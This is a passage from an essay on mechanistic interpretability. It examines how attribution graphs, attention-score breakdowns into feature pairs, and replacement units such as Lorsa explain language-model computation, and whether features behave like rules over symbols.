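Ameisen and colleagues give two examples in which the frozen part is what matters. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier word "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. This is correct but uninformative, because it doesn't explain how the model picks "Sally" out of all the earlier words. The model probably does so because "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time. Researchers had already worked out this mechanism in small models and named the attention heads that carry it out "induction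 heads", so the newer method reveals less here than the older one.

The other example is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". According to the graph, the main cause is a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". A chemistry question whose correct answer was B could produce much the same graph. Recognising 1945 as the right year required knowledge, and this step affected the answer by determining where the model attended. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases.

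A record of a computer's memory use would have the same gap if it listed the values fetched but not how the program computed their addresses. In an ordinary program, symbols determine the addresses. The original graphs can't show whether features determine attention in a similar way, which is an empirical question.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

To compute an attention pattern, a head gives each earlier position a score. It multiplies the stream at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at the earlier position by another to get a key. The score is the dot product of the query and the key. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

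Since the stream is a sum of features and leftovers, the score is also a sum. Ge and colleagues used this fact in 2024, but their formula for the score left out the error terms that appear in their formula for the stream. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, included them:

$$s_{qk} = \Big(\sum_i a_i\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_q\Big)^{\top} W_{QK}\,\Big(\sum_j a'_j\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_k\Big)$$

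The left and right brackets are the residual stream at the query and key positions. Each is the sum of active features, a constant vector **b** and an error. *W*<sub>QK</sub> combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term *a*<sub>i</sub>*a*′<sub>j</sub>**d**<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*W*<sub>QK</sub>**d**<sub>j</sub> for every pair of features, plus terms that involve the constant or an error.

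With invented numbers, the score that the second "Aunt" gives to "Sally" might break down like this:

| Query side, at "Aunt" | Key side, at "Sally" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for "Aunt" | Feature for an aunt's or uncle's name | 1.5 |
| Constant | Feature for any name | 0.8 |
| Error | All features | 0.4 |
| Everything | Error | 0.3 |
| **Score** | | **3.0** |

If the only other word is "visiting", with a score of 1.0, softmax gives "Sally" a weight of e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88. Without the first row, "Sally" would have a score of 1.5 and a weight of 0.62.

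Kamath and colleagues found that attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku work in two stages. First, when the model processes "Sally", some heads connect first names with the titles before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". This adds a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle at the position of "Sally". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads give high attention scores to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

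They tested the second stage by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of selected heads. This changed where those heads attended but left the feature in place for everything else. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. They had to change 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result, apparently because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

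A similar prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary". The query-side feature for "Mary" interacts with a key-side feature for the word after "Mary", and features for an aunt's or uncle's name separately interact with each other. The cross-pairings, such as "Mary" with the aunt's-name feature, contribute little. This looks like two distinct conditions, which is encouraging for the comparison with symbols, although Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification.

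The method also filled part of the gap in the multiple-choice example. The heads that fetch the answer attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. Suppressing that feature on B and adding it to A or C changed the model's answer, so here a feature does determine the selection. But Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

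### Heads that transform and compare

Some heads also change the meaning of what they move. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). In the graph, features for smallness have edges to features for largeness, and Kamath and colleagues traced these edges to a limited set of heads. When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to offer synonyms of "small", such as "faible". The heads behind these edges therefore perform a step of the reasoning as they move information.

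In another case, the model's answer depends on which heads carry information between features. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that the later features received input from broadly similar features on the word "banana" in both cases, but through different heads. They found no clear evidence that the model first retrieves "yellow" and then compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected.

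| Query and key features | Score in "concordance" heads | Score in "discordance" heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raised | Lowered |
| Red and banana | Lowered | Raised |

The concordance heads turn the banana features into a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes". The discordance heads turn them into a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". On the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature, but only on the query side of these heads. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". A graph that doesn't separate the heads would show similar causes for opposite answers.

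The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", which suggests they compare many kinds of properties. A symbolic program could do this with a rule containing a variable, such as "if the two properties match, answer yes".

It is less clear that this comparison applies to individual features. Kamath and colleagues found the tendency to favour matches or mismatches in the matrix *W*<sub>QK</sub>, without using any features. In the simplest matrix that favours matches, the score is the dot product of the two streams. If both streams are (3, 1), the score is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, whichever features we divide them into. The terms add up to the score for any dictionary of features, good or bad, so this is no evidence for a particular dictionary. The evidence has to come from showing that a few understandable pairs of features dominate the sum, and from intervening on those pairs. So far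 it covers a handful of prompts.

### What the sums leave unexplained

A breakdown of one score doesn't explain the final attention pattern, because softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. In the numerical example, if the score of "visiting" rose from 1.0 to 3.0, the weight of "Sally" would fall from 0.88 to 0.50 even though every entry in its table stayed the same. Researchers can inspect the other positions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibition that matters.

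In many models, attention also depends on positional information that no feature of the residual stream represents. These models use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key calculation according to where the two tokens are, without putting that information in the stream.

An effect that crosses five layers with ten attention heads each can pass through one head or none at every layer, so it has 11<sup>5</sup>, or 161,051, possible routes. To explain attention without considering so many routes, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the edges then pass through the original MLP layers, so they again depend on the prompt, which transcoders were meant to prevent.

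*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates the attention score for every pair of features directly from a head's weights, so the results don't depend on a prompt. The scores identify features that attend to only a few others and features that many others attend to. They show which interactions are possible, but not which occur when the model processes real text.

### Replacing attention with sparse units

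A more ambitious approach is to do for attention what transcoders do for MLP layers. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to train a layer with many simple heads to imitate a real attention layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the researchers couldn't overcome the difficulties of training it. They also trained features that several heads could carry together. When they restricted each feature to one head, two to four times as many features had to be active for the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread single attention operations over several heads, much as they spread features over neurons.

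He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a replacement layer called Lorsa. They trained about 32,000 small units to replace the 32 heads in each attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 128 units active per token. Each unit reads one direction at the earlier positions and writes one direction at the current position, like a feature that works across positions. In tests on the smaller Pythia-160M, the units were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features.

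On the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the end of the text. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so the units identify it together even though none of them stands for 36 alone.

Each unit moves a single direction, but it uses many dimensions to determine where to attend. He and colleagues would have preferred to compare a single direction on each side, but performance dropped significantly when they reduced the number of dimensions. They therefore kept the same number as in the original heads, which is 128 for Llama. They think this suggests that the choice of where to attend may be inherently multidimensional. If so, a list of feature pairs can describe the choice, but the model may not make it pair by pair.

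Many of Lorsa's units never became active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that starting training from directions the original heads use sharply reduced the number of inactive units and improved accuracy.

Graphs with such units became publicly available in April 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool for Qwen3-1.7B that combines transcoders with Lorsa units, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. Each attention unit is a node in the graph, and users can see which feature pairs made it attend where it did. The announcement includes a new version of the Dallas graph but no figures for how well the transcoders and Lorsa units together reproduce the model.

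In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further until they used very few connections between tokens. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections, while its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads then carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. This shows that a model can do the same task with far simpler attention, though the heads in the ordinary model may have been doing something more complicated.

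### Wires, buses and addresses

Of these routes, the residual stream is the easiest to reconcile with the comparison to a symbol system. It adds up what it receives and delivers it imperfectly, as a noisy bus in a computer would. The linear path in a skip transcoder is harder to reconcile, because it computes part of an MLP layer's output without using the features. This counts against the claim that all of the computation runs over features, but is compatible with some of it doing so.

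Attention could be evidence for or against the view that transformer computation runs over features as rules run over symbols. Attention heads select a source and transform its content, so they compute as well as carry information. But a classical computer also selects what to fetch, and it is still a symbol system because its symbols control the selection. In the Aunt Sally, multiple-choice and banana examples, changing features on one side of a head redirected the attention and changed the answer, so those features have some of the control that symbols would have.

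Features may account for only part of an attention score. The score multiplies the residual streams at two positions, so errors, the parts of a stream that the features don't capture, can enter from both. If features supplied 80% of what a head reads at each position, and the errors were aligned with them, pairs of features would account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. Kamath and colleagues don't report the actual share. Researchers could test how much it matters by computing every score from only the feature pairs and constant terms, then running the model with the resulting attention patterns. If the model's answers stayed the same, the features would be enough to determine where it attends, even if it doesn't compare positions feature by feature.

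## Do the connections between features hold as general rules?

An attribution graph describes one run of the model on one prompt, whereas a classical rule covers every case with the right form. The graph for 36 + 59 could be entirely accurate and still not show whether the same features would add 16 and 29. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own graphs as only "locally valid" and think research on circuits should aim for connections that are valid everywhere.

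Only the part of each virtual weight that runs through attention heads depends on the prompt, and the rest is fixed. We therefore need to know whether the fixed weights form rules that make sense, and whether each feature keeps the same role across prompts.

### Adding two-digit numbers

The best evidence for general connections comes from addition, where researchers can check a feature on every problem in a chosen range. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and the model got all of them right. The researchers plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid, with one square for each problem.

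The plots revealed several types of feature. An operand feature responds to one of the two numbers, so its plot has stripes. A sum feature responds to the total, so its plot has diagonal lines, because problems with the same total lie on a diagonal. A lookup feature responds to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9. On 36 + 59, the main paths run through these features:

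| Path | Operand features | Lookup feature | Sum feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |
| Approximate size | Near 30; near 59 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Near 92 |

The two results together determine the answer, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers reversed the lookup features for 6 and 9, the model's answer spread over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if the model had lost the last digit but kept the approximate size.

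The lookup features are there because a feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If *x* and *y* contribute separately, its input is *h*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), and therefore

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its input would have to be above the threshold for both. Those two inputs add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter would also be above the threshold, and the feature would wrongly respond to it. A feature for a single pair of digits avoids this problem, and a later feature can collect all the pairs that give the same result. The model's own neurons have much the same restriction, so the lookup step is probably not just an artifact of the transcoder.

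Ameisen and colleagues then examined the fixed weights between features, using only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs whose sum ends in 5. So the connections found on 36 + 59 are part of a wider pattern. If the lookup feature for 6 and 9 responds to the digits in either order, it covers 200 of the 10,000 problems.

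The same lookup feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the model predicts that year. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is very good evidence for a general connection, because the feature had the expected effect in a context that looks nothing like "calc: 36+59=".

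However, Ameisen and colleagues think the model adds using "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last few layers. In the method taught in schools, you add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. The model's size path instead estimates the sum, and the estimate has to be close enough to select the right number ending in 5. If it estimated 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85 rather than 95.

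### Reading the weights outside arithmetic

Ameisen and colleagues found most other fixed connections hard to understand. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were with features that had no clear relation to games. The main cause seems to be interference between features that share the residual stream. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

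A rule that never applies does no harm, and ordinary programs contain code that never runs. But it means we can't tell from the weights alone which connections matter. The researchers therefore adjusted each weight *V*<sub>ij</sub>, from feature *i* to feature *j*, according to how the two features behave on real text:

$$V^{\text{adjusted}}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

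Here *a*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>j</sub> are the activations, and 𝔼 is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the typical activation of the source when the target is active. If the fraction is 2 and the weight is 0.6, the adjusted weight is 1.2. A weight of 3 between features that are never active together becomes 0.

More of the game feature's strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But some connections with extremely small weights now ranked near the top because their features often occur together, so the ranking partly reflects the text rather than the model's connections. The adjustment also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is 0. A rule of the form "if X, then not Y" would therefore disappear from the list if it always held.

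### Features that are narrower than their labels

A connection that is the same everywhere is still not a general rule if the feature it starts from is active in only some of the relevant cases. In the earlier test with "during", for example, no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with that word. Ameisen and colleagues also found that such features became less general as the transcoders grew. Larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activity better, so improving the reconstruction can make the rules narrower.

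In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) discusses several ways this happens. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a more general one. An autoencoder with a feature for the name "Lily" may learn a second feature for women's names other than Lily, because then only one has to be active at a time. A rule that starts from the second feature doesn't cover Lily, so the model needs another connection for that name.

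In feature composition, a large autoencoder replaces features for shapes and colours with features for combinations such as "blue square" and "red circle". With two shapes and three colours, it needs six features instead of five, but only one is active for each object instead of two. A rule about all blue objects then has to cover both "blue square" and "blue circle". Grindrod also mentions duplication, in which autoencoders trained on different layers learn many of the same features. Cross-layer transcoders reduce duplication, but their sparsity penalty still favours absorption and composition.

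These problems may come from the dictionary rather than the model. The model could have one state for "blue" that the autoencoder divides between several features. Grindrod compares this to printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. We could rebuild many words from shared columns, but the columns wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings. Similarly, rebuilding a model's activity from narrow features doesn't show that the model's own rules are narrow.

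Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer type, are trained to make some features more general than others. This reduces absorption and composition, although Grindrod doubts that the resulting features are basic units of meaning. To be comparable to symbols, the features would only need to keep the same role wherever they are active.

### Testing groups of features on many prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) shows that a feature's role can be misread from a single prompt. In Gemma 2 2B's graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature is most active on "is", which makes it look like a feature for that word. On other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", but most strongly just before the word "capital", so its role is apparently to promote "capital".

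Their method runs each feature on several related prompts and uses fixed rules to sort the features into labelled groups. To test these, they suppressed the groups for one item, such as Texas, strengthened the groups for another, and checked whether the model gave the answer for the second item. For comparison, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers.

| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
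|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The result for capitals extends the swap of Texas for California to every ordered pair of U.S. states. A program formed the groups, so the result is less open to the objection that the researchers selected convenient features. They also let attention respond to the changes.

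But the test was lenient. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried changing the features for the city, state and capital in every combination, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. Strengthening the features for "Austin" can produce "Austin" without any step from a state to its capital, so a success isn't always evidence of that step. Some states, including Nevada and Vermont, rarely worked as targets, perhaps because the model seldom predicts their capitals anyway. That would count against a general rule, which should return the capital of any state regardless of how often the model predicts it.

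In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also compared graphs across prompts, but their graphs trace what makes a concept such as toxicity or truthfulness detectable inside the model, rather than what makes the model predict a word. Graphs for the same concept shared a core of features and differed in the less central ones. This suggests that some features recur in the same role. It doesn't show that the connections between them recur, because the same features could influence one another differently on each prompt.

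### A perfect graph would still consist of labelled nodes

Even a graph with no errors, in which every connection held on every prompt, would look like Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine with labelled nodes. Each feature has a single activation and can only excite or inhibit other features.

The lookup feature labeled "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and the operand feature labeled "ends in 6" are separate nodes with an arrow between them. Only their labels are nested, as "A" is in "A and B", and the replacement model would still answer 95 if we changed the labels. To add 7 and 9, the model needs another lookup feature with its own connections, whereas a classical rule for conjunctions applies to "C and D" without any additions.

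Someone could reply that a table of specific if-then rules is still a set of operations over symbols. A program that looks up the sum of any two digits in a stored table is ordinary software, and people who add on paper rely on the same table, memorised at school. It would be strange to say that a calculation stops being symbolic because one of its steps is a lookup.

I think this reply is right about the individual steps. A table entry can meet the requirement that the same operation apply wherever its condition is met, and the entry for 6 and 9 seems to come close, since it works in both sums and journal citations. But a table of unstructured nodes does not meet the requirement of combinatorial structure. Its symbols have no parts, so none of its rules can apply to an expression because of how the parts are arranged.

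The difference matters for longer problems. The school method has a general procedure for using its table, which is to move one column to the left and apply the same table again. This lets it add numbers of any length with only 100 entries for pairs of digits. A system made only of specific rules would need more rules, such as ones that use new size features for 436 + 259.

The model itself may still have structured representations. A transcoder gives every feature one activation and one threshold, so it will turn any process into a network of such nodes, even a process that uses variables. The vector a lookup feature writes might contain one direction for 6 and another for 9, and later layers might respond to each separately. An attribution graph treats the feature as a single item, so evidence for variables has to come from other methods.

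### Variables in attention heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. After "cat dog cat" and "sun ice sun", for example, "pen cup" should be followed by "pen". The researchers chose the words at random, so the model couldn't rely on familiar associations. It was right 95% of the time.

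They identified three groups of attention heads that appear to carry out the task in order:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it repeats.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the word that currently has that role and copy it.

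The last step resembles following a pointer in a computer program, where a variable holds the location of a value and the program fetches whatever is stored there.

To test for variables, the researchers copied activity between two prompts with the same correct answer. One prompt might contain "cat dog cat" and end with "pen cup", so the answer is "pen" by the ABA rule. The other contains "dog cat cat" and ends with "cup pen", so the answer is "pen" by the ABB rule. If the abstraction and induction heads carried the word itself, copying their output from the second prompt to the first would still favour "pen". If they carried the role B, it would favour "cup", the second word of the unfinished example. Copying their output shifted the model towards the answer predicted by the role, which is "cup" in this example.

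Removing any of the three groups made the probability of the correct answer fall rapidly to zero, whereas removing other heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all heads were gone. The variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the output of the abstraction and induction heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think the model only approximates the symbolic procedure. Even so, this is much closer to a classical operation than anything in the addition graphs, because one mechanism handles words the model has probably never seen in that arrangement.

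Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a similar task to find out when such mechanisms develop. They averaged a network's activity at the end of many ABA examples and, separately, of many ABB examples. Then they gave the network a new prompt, subtracted one average from its activity and added the other. When the training data was varied, this made the network follow the opposite rule almost every time.

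In another version, each word appeared in only one role during training. The networks still answered nearly every ordinary test prompt correctly, but the swap almost never worked. The networks had apparently learned which role each word plays, and one with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed those roles. This confirms that correct answers alone can't show whether a network applies a general operation.

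Neither study shows that the operations run over sparse features. Yang and colleagues copied and removed the output of whole attention heads, and Li and Webb swapped averaged activity. A transcoder or an autoencoder might have a feature for "the last word repeats the second", but neither study looked for one. The usual attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they would show "pen" exciting the output but miss the most important step, in which a retrieval head selects "pen" because of its role.

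Li and Webb's networks also applied the rule differently from Llama. They developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two groups of heads. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream. Under only one of the two rules, later layers appeared to rotate these parts so that the right word ended up where the output step reads it.

Such a rotation would work for any word, as an operation on a variable should. But like the sign changes in Smolensky's scheme, it acts on the word's whole vector and gives the same result however we divide that vector into features. A transformer could therefore follow a general rule without applying it to sparse features.
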